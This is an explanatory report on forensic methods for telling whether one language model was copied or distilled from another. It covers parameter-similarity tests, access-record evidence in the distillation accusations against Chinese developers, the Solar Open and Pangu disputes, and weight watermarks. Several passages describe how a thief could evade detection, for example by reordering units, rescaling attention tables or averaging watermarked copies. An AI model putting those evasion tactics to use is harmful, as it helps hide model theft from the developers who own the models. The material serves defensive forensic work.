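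A small p-value from this test shows that a model is connected to the training order, but not necessarily that its parameters were copied. The standard Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters share a published training order but no parameters, and all match that order with p-values below 10^−23. If the claimant has kept its order secret, separate training on the same order is a much less likely explanation. The test can then also help show which model came first, because a model completed before the claimant shuffled its data cannot reflect the shuffle.

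That argument depends on a genuine record of the training order. A dishonest claimant could query the suspect first, sort the passages by the probabilities it gave them and present the result as its training order. An assessor should therefore insist on a record fixed before the dispute began. Developers may also not want to reveal their training data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. They estimated that the queries for a typical test would cost about 179 dollars at May 2025 prices for one of OpenAI's smaller models.

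### Distillation and the evidence from access records

Distillation passes on behaviour without parameters, so a close match in answers cannot by itself show that anyone copied the parameters. Six of the seven groups in the Stemma experiment include a model labelled "distillation", but each started from the parameters of its group's base model and then learned from another model's answers. One is a Mistral model trained on answers from a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The researchers counted it as related to Mistral, the source of its parameters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how Stemma would score a model that started from random parameters and learned from the claimant's answers.

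Failing to find a match does not rule out distillation either. A rival might have distilled only one skill, such as coding, that the claimant's comparison did not test. Claimants therefore rely mainly on their access records.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share is therefore about 1 per cent, and the total is little guide to the strength of the case against any one company.

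Anthropic said it identified the campaigns with "high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata, patterns of use and reports from unnamed industry partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, one network controlled more than 20,000 accounts and mixed its requests with ordinary traffic. The suspicious prompts were numerous, repetitive and concentrated on particular skills. In one case described in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which would be useful training material. Anthropic said it used request metadata to trace those accounts to specific researchers.

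Such records can show that someone collected answers and can help identify who it was, but they do not show that the answers were used to train a particular model. The MiniMax allegation comes closest to making that connection. Anthropic said that it detected the campaign while MiniMax was still training the model it intended to release, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. The timing fits distillation, but MiniMax's own training records would be much better evidence. An assessor would also need to see Anthropic's logs, because Anthropic kept them and chose what to publish.

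OpenAI had made a similar complaint in a letter dated 12 February to a US House committee on competition with China. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Computer Weekly quotes the letter's claims about unauthorised resellers and intermediary services that hid who was making the requests. Tom's Hardware says that, unlike Anthropic's account, earlier accusations by OpenAI and other American companies lacked a detailed explanation.

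When the NSA, CISA and the FBI made their accusations in September 2026, they may have had evidence that a private developer lacks, but an assessor should ask whether that evidence is independent or comes from the developers' logs. Two accusations based on the same records do not confirm each other.

TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three accused companies had responded to Anthropic's allegations by the time it was published. Liu (2026) reported in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's allegations either. The companies' silence is not an admission, and it leaves the accusers' accounts untested.

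Others have challenged the accusations. Computer Weekly points out that American developers also face claims over training data, and that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That bears on how a court or the public might judge the conduct, but not on whether the requests took place. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports a more direct objection to the US claims about that model. Researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation, and some credited the model's technical innovations. To answer them, an accuser would have to link specific requests to the data on which Moonshot trained K3.

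## Comparing the parameters of two models

A claimant who has only answers and access records must infer what happened inside the rival's company. An assessor who can read both parameter files can examine whether one set of parameters was derived from the other. Comparing the files position by position won't show this, because a thief can reorder and mix the parameters freely. Researchers have therefore looked for quantities that stay the same after such rewriting, change only a little during ordinary training, and differ between independent models.

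### Quantities that survive a rewrite

The attention calculation supplies a good candidate, the product QKᵀ, which stays the same when a thief replaces Q with QC and K with KC⁻ᵀ. The thief can also put the rows of both tables in a new order, which amounts to multiplying them by a permutation matrix P. After both changes the product is

(PQC)(PKC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = PQCC⁻¹KᵀPᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ

C has cancelled out, and P only moves rows and columns around.

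Suppose Q has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and K has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then QKᵀ has the rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). If C has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the thief replaces Q with QC, which has the rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), and K with KC⁻ᵀ, which has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both tables have changed, but their product is the same. Swapping the two rows in each table changes the product's rows to (1, 0) and (3, 1).

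An examiner still needs a way to compare products whose rows and columns may be in different orders. Zhang and colleagues use singular values for this in SELF, their measure of the distance between two models. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches space in different directions. Reordering rows and columns doesn't change them, and in the example they are 3.30 and 0.30 both before and after the swap.

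SELF takes the 256 largest singular values of QKᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the smaller table QᵀK from each of a model's first eight layers. The eigenvalues are a related set of stretching factors, and the rewriting leaves them unchanged too. SELF then scales each list to the same length, which leaves 4,096 numbers for a model of any size. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their lists, and SELF counts the models as related if it is under 24.

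Fine-tuning changes the singular values, but a theorem called Weyl's inequality implies that none can shift by more than the largest singular value of the change to the matrix. CodeLlama looks unrelated to Llama 2 in a plain cosine comparison, but its SELF distance from Llama 2 is only 12.7. The largest distance among the related models was 23.3, for a version of Llama 2 that researchers had pruned from 7 billion parameters to 1.3 billion.

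Zhang and colleagues also tested SELF on LeaFBench, a collection of 65 public models that descend from seven base models. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, SELF detected 97.9 per cent of the related ones. The threshold of 24 gave an accuracy of 99.6 per cent, but the researchers chose 24 partly because it did best on this collection. They had also chosen to compare the first eight layers because those separated their example models most clearly. With the last eight layers, some unrelated models appeared closer than some related ones. The results would probably be a little worse on models that played no part in these choices.

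SELF builds on *HuRef*, in which Zeng, Wang and colleagues proposed a method for identifying a model's base. HuRef also uses E, the table that turns word fragments into lists of numbers, to calculate terms such as EQKᵀEᵀ for a sample of fragments. A thief who reorders Q and K must reorder the columns of E to match, so P cancels as well. The examiner then compares the two models' terms by cosine similarity.

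A claimant could make unrelated models look similar by choosing the sample. Zhang and colleagues searched automatically for fragments that would make Llama 2-7B look like Qwen1.5-7B, an unrelated model. After 100 rounds, the similarity had risen from 28 to 95 per cent without any change to either model. If a method depends on inputs, the assessor should choose them, not the claimant.

### Comparing what the models compute

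REEF, a method from 2025, compares the numbers that two models compute on the way to an answer. The examiner runs the same few hundred texts through both models and records the list of numbers at one layer. This gives a table X for one model and Y for the other, with a row for each text. After subtracting each column's average, the examiner calculates a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

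CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each entry of the table XXᵀ measures how similar the first model's numbers are for a pair of texts, and YYᵀ does the same for the second model. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results, and the bars mean magnitude, so CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Reordering or rotating the columns of X doesn't change XXᵀ, and scaling cancels out in the division.

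REEF recognises related models even after heavy alteration. Llemma scores 99.6 per cent against Llama 2 despite its long further training. But many unrelated models also score highly. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran REEF on 90 pairs of independent models and got an average of 42 per cent for models with 7 billion parameters and 47 per cent for those with 13 billion. Llama 2-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B, which share no parameters, scored 94.8 per cent. The score also depends on the texts used for the comparison. When Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2-7B with the unrelated Mistral-7B on five collections of text, the score ranged from 20 to 68 per cent.

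A likely reason is that models trained on similar material sort texts in similar ways. If so, REEF has the same problem as comparing the models' answers, even though it compares their internal representations.

Zeng and colleagues kept the CKA formula but applied it to the parameters. Their method, AWM, first undoes any reordering. It takes the rows of E for word fragments that both models use, and calculates the cosine similarity between every column of one model's table and every column of the other's. For a model with 4,096 columns, this takes about 16.8 million comparisons. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of columns with the greatest total similarity, ignoring signs. AWM applies this pairing, and any changes of sign, to the first model's Q and K tables, calculates CKA for each table in each layer, and averages the results. Any remaining rotation and scaling don't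 affect CKA.

The test set had 60 derived models, ten for each of six kinds of change: fine-tuning, long further training, reinforcement learning, pruning, the addition of image or sound input, and upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by reusing its parameters to build the experts. None of the 90 unrelated pairs used as controls scored above 1.5 per cent, while the listed relatives of Llama 2 scored between 96.6 and 99.99 per cent. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which its developers had trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, has a score of about 38 per cent when calculated from the published statistics. HuRef could not tell that model from an unrelated one.

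AWM separated all 60 derived pairs from all 90 unrelated ones. The narrowest gap was for Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by pruning a model eight times its size. Its score works out at about 3.8 per cent, which is low but well above the highest score for an unrelated pair. With only 90 unrelated pairs, the true false positive rate could still be about 3 per cent, or somewhat higher because those pairs came from only 20 models.

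### Shuffling as a test of chance

Interpreting a score of 3.8 per cent requires knowing how often independent models would reach it. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues found a way to work this out using only the two models. Their method relies on the order of a model's hidden units being arbitrary. If the same training run had started with its units in another order, it would have produced the same model with its units in that order. So if the claimant's model and the suspect are independent, the original order of the claimant's units should fit the suspect no better than a random order.

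The examiner measures the similarity of the two files as they are, then shuffles the hidden units of the claimant's model and measures again, many times over. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the true order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If four of 99 shuffles match the suspect at least as well as the true order does, p is 5/100, or 0.05. If none does, p is 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 shuffles. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues used 99 shuffles and measured the distance between the complete lists of parameters. When they compared Llama 2-7B with its derivatives CodeLlama and Llemma, p was 0.01. When they compared it with four independent models, p was between 0.26 and 0.98. Earlier researchers had dismissed the raw distance as unreliable because some derived models lie further from their source than unrelated models do. Ranking the distance against the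 distances for shuffles of the same file removes this problem.

Reaching a p-value of one in a million this way would take a million shuffles, so the researchers also devised a shortcut. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with its most similar counterpart in the other. In a derived model, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing comes to this:

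r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is how far each unit's partner is from its expected place. If units 1 to 5 of one model pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the other, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For independent models the pairing is a random order, so r is usually close to zero and a formula gives its p-value without any shuffling.

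Each layer gives its own p-value, and a standard technique called Fisher's method combines them into one. If 32 layers each have an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value is about one in 60 million. All 69 pairs of related models in the study had negligible p-values, and those for Llama 2-7B and its relatives were too small for the software to represent.

The p-value is exact if the random starting values and the training procedure of the claimant's model both treat every hidden unit alike. Standard methods do this, but a procedure that trained some units faster than others according to their position would not. The suspect model doesn't have to meet any conditions, so a small p-value is valid evidence even if the claimant doesn't trust the accused developer.

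A high p-value doesn't clear the accused, because a thief who shuffles the stolen model's units after fine-tuning will get one. A dishonest claimant could also get a tiny p-value by reordering the units of its own, independent model to line up with the suspect's, which wouldn't change the model's answers. The assessor therefore needs some assurance that the claimant's file is the one that came out of training.

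Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues' robust version works even if the hidden units of either model have been reordered. It uses gated layers, where each hidden unit has two sets of incoming parameters and multiplies their results together. The examiner runs the same texts through both models and pairs the units of one model with those of the other twice, first using the results from one set of parameters and then using the results from the other. A thief who moves a unit has to move both sets together, or the model breaks. The two pairings therefore agree if one model is a copy of the other, whatever order the units are in, but should agree only by chance if the models are independent.

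No theorem guarantees that this version's output is a valid p-value. But its outputs for the 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be, and its output was almost zero for every related pair. This version can also compare single layers. The researchers used it to work out which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when it pruned that model into Llama 3.2-3B. For models without gated layers, they trained a gated imitation of the relevant part and tested that. This gave about 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and between 0.36 and 0.77 for three unrelated pairs.

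Such a test would be hardest to pass correctly when two honest developers used the same training recipe. To imitate this case, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues trained two models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same data, changing only the random starting parameters and the order of the data. They compared the models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion word fragments. The robust test gave values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03, and the other tests gave values between 0.06 and 0.93. The researchers interpreted these results as showing no false alarms.

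Taken alone, the last robust value, 0.027, would pass the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but chance would produce at least one value that low in roughly one in ten sets of four. The four values do fall steadily as training goes on, however, and 18 billion tokens is under 1 per cent of what Meta used for Llama 2. A longer run would show whether the decline was a coincidence.

### How a random start leaves its mark

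Another test gives a p-value for reordered copies by comparing only the two E tables. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, calculate the rotation that best turns one table into the other. For independent models this is a random rotation. For a copy with reordered units it is close to a pure reordering. They find the reordering that agrees best with the rotation and call the degree of agreement c. Its highest possible value is n, the number of columns. The p-value is then roughly

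p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! corrects for having searched through every possible order.

To test this on a difficult case, the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its vocabulary and E table with new ones, and trained it further. With n = 896, n! is about 10^2,258. After 1.6 billion fragments, c was 94.5, which makes the exponential about 10^−1,939. That is not small enough to offset n!, so the test found nothing. After 12 billion fragments, c had reached 325.9 and p was about 10^−20,806, because the new table had adapted to the old layers, which still held Qwen's parameters.

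Zhang and Goldstein also trained four small models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two collections of text. A seed is a number that determines a model's starting parameters. Models with the same seed matched even though they had learned from different texts, and learning from the same texts did not make models with different seeds match. Tong et al. likewise found in *SeedPrints* that a model's starting parameters leave a mark that persists through training.

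Programmers often leave the seed at a default value. Two teams that used the same public code, architecture and seed could therefore begin with identical parameters, and all of these tests might then report a relationship even though nobody had copied anything. A p-value of 10^−20,806 rules out a coincidence between two separate random starts, but it doesn't show that the starts were separate. An assessor can check that by asking both parties for their seeds.

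### The accusation against Solar Open

In January 2026 the South Korean company Sionic AI accused another, Upstage, of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. Sionic AI's evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' layer-normalisation parameters. Layer normalisation puts the numbers entering a part of the model on a common scale, then multiplies each one by a learned parameter. Sionic AI apologised after Upstage held a public session and showed its training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

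Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains what had gone wrong. Layer-normalisation parameters usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so two lists of them tend to point in broadly the same direction even when their values follow different patterns. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), whose similarity is −1. Sionic AI repeated its comparison with the averages removed and added two models whose history it knew.

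| Pair | Relationship | Raw cosine | After removing the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | fine-tuned from it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The 0.95 figure is an average over all layers, while the original 0.99 matches the most similar single layer. On the raw measure, Microsoft's Phi appeared at least as close to GLM as Solar did. Comparing GLM with one unrelated model would have revealed the problem before the accusation was made.

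Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM, in case Upstage had reordered the layers. Corresponding layers had an average raw cosine of 0.950 and the others 0.940, so on average a layer of Solar resembled the other layers of GLM almost as much as the corresponding one. If Solar were a copy, the difference should be much larger.

The corrected figure of 0.01 removes the evidence for copying but doesn't establish independence, because the comparison still goes position by position and a copy with reordered units would also score close to zero. It covers only about 190,000 parameters, roughly 0.0002 per cent of the model. INTELLECT-3 isn't a demanding control either, since its fine-tuning changed only about 0.1 per cent of these parameters in the deepest layers. Sionic AI concludes that layer normalisation alone cannot show whether one model was derived from another,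 and recommends HuRef and REEF for a fuller analysis. REEF gives unrelated models high scores, so AWM or the robust shuffling test would be a safer choice. Upstage's logs and checkpoints were better evidence against the accusation because they concern how the model was made.

### The accusation against Pangu Pro MoE

In July 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues accused Huawei in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* of building its mixture-of-experts model Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied this and said it had not built the model by further training another company's. Pangu's documentation describes training on 13 trillion word fragments.

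The accusers reduce each table of attention parameters to its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers spread around their average. Each layer has four such tables (Q, K, V and O), so a model yields four curves with one point per layer. The accusers put the curves on a common scale and calculate the correlation between the corresponding curves of two models. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curves to the length of the other's.

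For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared this with other pairs among twelve models, including several from the Qwen and Llama families. Most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. They also showed that the curves stay much the same in known derived models, including Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own smaller models. That upcycling is the closest parallel to what the researchers alleged about Pangu.

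A correlation of 0.927 is unusual enough to need an explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. A curve with one point per layer has only a few dozen numbers, and curves that follow a common trend correlate without any copying. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 9 have a correlation of 0.95 because both rise. Since correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 were normal in the study's own comparison, a p-value that tests against a true correlation of zero is of little use to an assessor. The assessor needs to know how often independent models with similar designs exceed 0.9, and twelve models are too few to estimate this.

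Later researchers tested the method alongside others. The table gives the percentage of derived models each method detected when at most 1 per cent of unrelated pairs were wrongly flagged. The figures for AWM's test set come from Zeng and colleagues. Those for LeaFBench come from Zhang and Goldstein, except for SELF's, which its developers measured.

| Method | What it compares | AWM's test set | LeaFBench |
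|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | numbers computed from sample texts | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Yoon and colleagues' method | spread of the attention parameters in each layer | 75.0 | 99.2 |
| HuRef | products of parameter tables, with sample fragments | 86.7 | 94.3 |
| SELF | singular values and eigenvalues of products | not tested | 97.9 |
| AWM | Q and K after matching the columns | 100 | not tested |
| Zhang and Goldstein's method | rotation between the E tables | not tested | 100 |

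The accusers' method did very well on LeaFBench, which contains no pruned or upcycled models. On AWM's test set, which does, it detected eight of ten upcycled models and three of the ten with long further training. If the accusers are right, Pangu is an upcycled model with very long further training. These detection rates also depend on a threshold set with known independent models, and Yoon and colleagues compared 0.927 with a much smaller group of such models.

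A thief could also easily evade the method by doubling a layer's Q parameters and halving its K parameters. This leaves QKᵀ unchanged, but doubles one point on the Q curve and halves one on the K curve. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by recording the shape of each table's spectrum, the set of its squared singular values. Scaling or reordering a table doesn't change this shape. But the procedure assigns a model to the most similar of several candidate bases, so it would pick one even if the true source were not among them.

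A firmer check on Pangu is possible because Huawei and Alibaba have both published their models' parameters. Yoon and colleagues note that Pangu's vocabulary differs from Qwen's, which would hinder some comparisons, but AWM and the method of Zhang and Goldstein need only the fragments that both vocabularies share. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models and described it only as a model of unclear origin.

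The dispute remains unsettled because neither side has produced the kind of evidence that ended the Solar case. The accusers relied on a summary of the parameters that discards almost all the information in them, and Huawei denied the accusation. Early checkpoints from Pangu's training would show whether the model started from random numbers.

### Access and ancestry

Outsiders could examine Solar and Pangu only because the developers had published the parameters. If an accused developer keeps its parameters private, all of these tests require its cooperation or a court order. The developer might not have to reveal every parameter. Zhang and Goldstein's method compares one pair of tables at a time, so the E table alone may be enough if nobody has tried to disguise the copy. With SELF, the accused could calculate the 4,096 numbers itself and hand over only those. The assessor would then need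 a way to confirm that they came from the model that customers use.

Two models may still match because they share a public ancestor. For example, if Pangu Pro MoE derives from Qwen2.5-14B, it will also match other models built on Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei could not use such a match to accuse their developers of copying Pangu. Zhang and Goldstein say that their method can't reconstruct a family tree. If the ancestor is available, an assessor could subtract its parameters from both models and compare what remains. A model copied from the claimant's should contain the claimant's own changes as well as the ancestor's parameters. But separate fine-tuning on similar data may push parameters in similar directions, so this comparison would also need controls.

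## Watermarks written into the parameters

A developer can prepare for the problem of shared ancestry by writing a secret pattern into its model's parameters. A public ancestor would not contain the pattern, and an independent model would contain it only by chance. Because the developer chooses the pattern at random, an assessor can calculate how often chance would produce it, without finding control models. The method works only if the developer adds the pattern before the theft and the pattern survives whatever the thief does to the parameters.

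### Hiding a string of bits

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed what they believed was the first such scheme and tested it on a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. The developer first chooses a string of bits b (256 in the main experiment) and a secret key X, a table of random numbers with one row for each bit. The developer then picks a layer and averages its filters, the units that each detect one pattern in the picture, to get a single list of numbers w. In the experiment, w and each row of X had 576 numbers.

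The developer writes the bits into w during training. Ordinary training lowers an error E₀, which measures how badly the network does its job. The developer adds a penalty E_R and lowers the sum of the two:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ)

Here λ sets how much the penalty counts (0.01 in the experiment), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For each bit, the computer multiplies w entry by entry with that bit's row of the key and adds up the products. If the bit should be 1, the penalty shrinks as this total rises, and if the bit should be 0, it shrinks as the total falls. Reading the bits back takes only the key and the sign of each total:

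bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose w has three numbers, the key has the rows (1, 1, 2) and (−1, 0.5, 1), and the developer wants to store the bits 1 and 0. If w is (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), the totals are −0.1 and −0.35, which read as 0 and 0. The penalty pushes the first total upwards. If training moves w to (0.25, −0.45, 0.2), changing each number by at most 0.1, the totals become 0.2 and −0.275, which read as 1 and 0.

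In the real scheme, all 256 bits share the same 576 numbers. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) explains that the bits can still be read without error because the rows of a random key are almost at right angles to one another, so adjusting w for one bit hardly affects the others.

The marked network misclassified 7.97 per cent of test pictures and an unmarked one 8.04 per cent, a difference probably due to chance. Uchida and colleagues argue that because a network has more parameters than it needs, training could end at many equally good sets of parameter values, and the penalty only steers it to one that encodes the right bits. The watermark survived fine-tuning, and all of its bits remained after they pruned 65 per cent of the parameters.

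### The chance of a false match

The numbers in the key are as likely to be negative as positive. So for any list w that already exists when the developer draws the key, each total is equally likely to be positive or negative, and each bit read from an unmarked model has a 1/2 chance of matching the watermark. The probability that all 256 match is 2^−256, or about 9 × 10^−78.

A thief's changes may flip some bits, so an assessor might accept a partial match. The probability that an unmarked model matches at least 75 per cent of the bits, or 192 of 256, is

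Σ C(256, k) / 2^256 for k from 192 to 256 ≈ 2.4 × 10^−16

where C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 256. That is about one in 4 × 10^15. An unmarked model matches 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so 192 is eight standard deviations above the average.

This calculation assumes nothing about how the accused developer trained its model, but it does assume that the claimant chose the key without looking at the suspect's parameters. Anyone who has the suspect's file can draw a random key, compute the totals and multiply every row that gives the wrong bit by −1. The altered key looks just as random and extracts all 256 bits from an unmarked model. The figure of 2.4 × 10^−16 is therefore evidence only if the claimant can show that it chose the key and the bits before seeing the suspect's parameters.

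The length of the string also matters. If it has only 32 bits, an unmarked model will match at least 75 per cent of them by chance about once in 286 tries.

### Three schemes for language models

*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) also reads each bit from the sign of a sum, but the developer writes the mark by editing the parameters directly instead of adding a training penalty. A secret key picks positions in many of the model's parameter tables and gives each position a bit and a sign. To read a bit, the examiner multiplies the parameter at each of its positions by that position's sign and adds up the results. A positive sum means 1. The developer leaves a sum alone if it is already at least 0.5 on the correct side of zero. Otherwise, the developer spreads the shortfall over the parameters that seem least likely to change later. For example, if the bit is 1, its sum is 0.1 and the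 developer can edit 200 of its positions, each of those parameters changes by 0.002. Several tables carry a copy of each bit, and the examiner decides the bit by a vote among the copies.

The mark holds 32 bits by default, and the researchers accept a claim when at least 75 per cent of them match. They tried 50 wrong keys against each of four marks and accepted one of these 200 false claims. If bits matched at random, about one false claim in 286 would be accepted, and that error rate would be poor evidence in court. But the researchers also stored 512 bits and read them all back correctly, and at that length the chance of a random 75 per cent match is about 5 × 10^−31.

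The experiments covered only the OPT family of language models, with between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest model's average score on three standard tests went from 47.5 to 47.3 per cent after four watermarks and three rounds of fine-tuning. That is weak evidence that the watermarks are harmless, because one of the tests has two options per question and the model scored about 50 per cent on it, roughly what guessing would achieve, so it had little ability to lose there.

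SEAL, the watermark by Dai and colleagues, stores its bits in what the model computes for facts it already gets right. The developer picks one fact for each bit, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and draws two random directions at right angles, one for 0 and the other for 1. The developer then edits the feed-forward parameters so that the list of numbers the model computes for "Paris" at a chosen layer points towards the direction for that bit's value, while the answer remains "France". To read the watermark, an examiner runs the same facts through the suspect model and checks which of the two directions each list is closer to.

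SEAL stores 64 bits by default, and the researchers also tried up to 1,024. On 15 standard tests, a 64-bit mark changed scores by an average of 2.2 percentage points and a 512-bit mark by 5.8. On MMLU, the exam-style test that Stemma also draws on, the changes were 4.5 and 9.7 points. Dai and colleagues call the effect negligible, but it might matter to a developer that competes on such scores.

They also propose claiming ownership only if every bit matches, which would happen by chance with an unmarked model about once in 2 × 10^19 tries. That seems needlessly strict. If an assessor allowed up to three wrong bits out of 64, the chance of a false match would still be only about 2 × 10^−15, and a stolen model would still be identified if fine-tuning had flipped a bit or two.

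Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PathMark* that earlier watermarks rely on every input passing through the marked parameters, but in a mixture-of-experts model an input may never reach the experts that carry the mark. A thief can also delete an expert, along with any mark in its parameters. PathMark therefore trains the router to send any input that contains a secret phrase through a chosen set of experts.

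Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, change the attention parameters and leave the router and experts unchanged. Their scheme, PPMoE, gives every customer a differently marked copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to the customer who received it. The developer prepares 64 small additions to the attention parameters, four alternatives for each of 16 slots. Each customer's copy gets one alternative per slot, which allows 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, different copies, equivalent to 32 bits. For the two models the researchers timed, preparing the additions took 1.3 and 2.1 hours on a single graphics processor, and making a copy for a new customer took 0.6 and 3.2 seconds.

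Each addition makes the router favour a particular expert when the input begins with a secret phrase, so the owner can read the mark by watching the router. The owner can also read the mark from the parameters, by subtracting the original model's attention parameters from the suspect's and estimating how much of each addition is in the difference. In unaltered copies, the estimate was above 0.9998 for additions the copy contained and about 0.0001 for the others.

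Averaged over five models, the marked versions kept 96.9 per cent of the originals' accuracy on four tasks, but some losses were much larger. One model fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent on reading comprehension, and another from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent on coding.

A different watermark for each customer would suit a case like Miqu, in which a customer's employee leaked Mistral's model. The watermark would identify the customer but not the employee, and it couldn't show whether the customer had leaked the file or someone had stolen it from them.

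### What survives ordinary changes

The table shows the percentage of the mark that the researchers could still read from the altered model. Where they tested several models or string lengths, the table gives the lowest result.

| Change to the marked model | SEAL | LineageMark | PPMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | over 99 | 100 at ordinary settings | 98 (from the router) |
| 8-bit quantisation | over 99 | 100 | 100 |
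| 4-bit quantisation | not tested | 90.6 | 100 |
| Pruning | not tested | 100 with 40% of parameters removed, 84.4 with 60% | 100 with half the experts deleted |
| Merging | over 99 | not tested | see below |

A partial match can still be strong evidence. LineageMark's 84.4 per cent means that 27 of 32 bits were right, and an unmarked model would get at least that many right by chance about once in 18,000 tries. After 4-bit quantisation, 29 bits were right, which would happen by chance about once in 780,000 tries.

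Some of the perfect scores come from easy tests. PPMoE's mark sits in the attention parameters, so deleting experts could not have affected the result. Its fine-tuning test ran for only 300 steps, with two texts in each. SEAL's merging test averaged the marked model with a fine-tuned version of itself, giving the marked model a 70 per cent share. Dai and colleagues also report that the mark survives distillation, but in that experiment the marked model was learning from another model's answers, so it kept its own parameters. The experiment did not test a new model that learned from a marked one. Gao and colleagues exclude that case from their aims because the new model receives none of the marked model's parameters.

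Zhang, Xu and Zhu looked for the point where their watermark begins to fail by raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. At 2,000 times their normal setting, 25 of the 32 bits (78 per cent) still matched.

The form of merging most relevant to PPMoE is an attack in which several customers average their differently marked copies. If two of five copies contain a certain addition, the average contains it at two-fifths strength, and the owner can use these fractions to identify the customers. With 10,000 customers and the standard 64 additions, Liu and colleagues always identified every member of groups of up to five. Larger groups were sometimes ambiguous, because different sets of customers can produce the same average.

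### Looking in the wrong place

All of this assumes that the examiner knows the position of each marked number. In the three-number example, the bits 1 and 0 were stored in w = (0.25, −0.45, 0.2). If a thief reorders the units so that the first two numbers change places, the totals become 0.2 and 0.775, and the examiner reads 1 and 1. Swapping the first two columns of the key would recover the mark, but an examiner who doesn't know about the reordering gets the wrong answer.

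Uchida and colleagues anticipated part of this by averaging the filters, which makes their order within the marked layer irrelevant. But reordering the filters of the previous layer changes the order of the numbers in w, and rescaling individual filters changes the average. LineageMark has the same weakness because its key specifies positions by layer, row and column. Zhang, Xu and Zhu did not test reordering.

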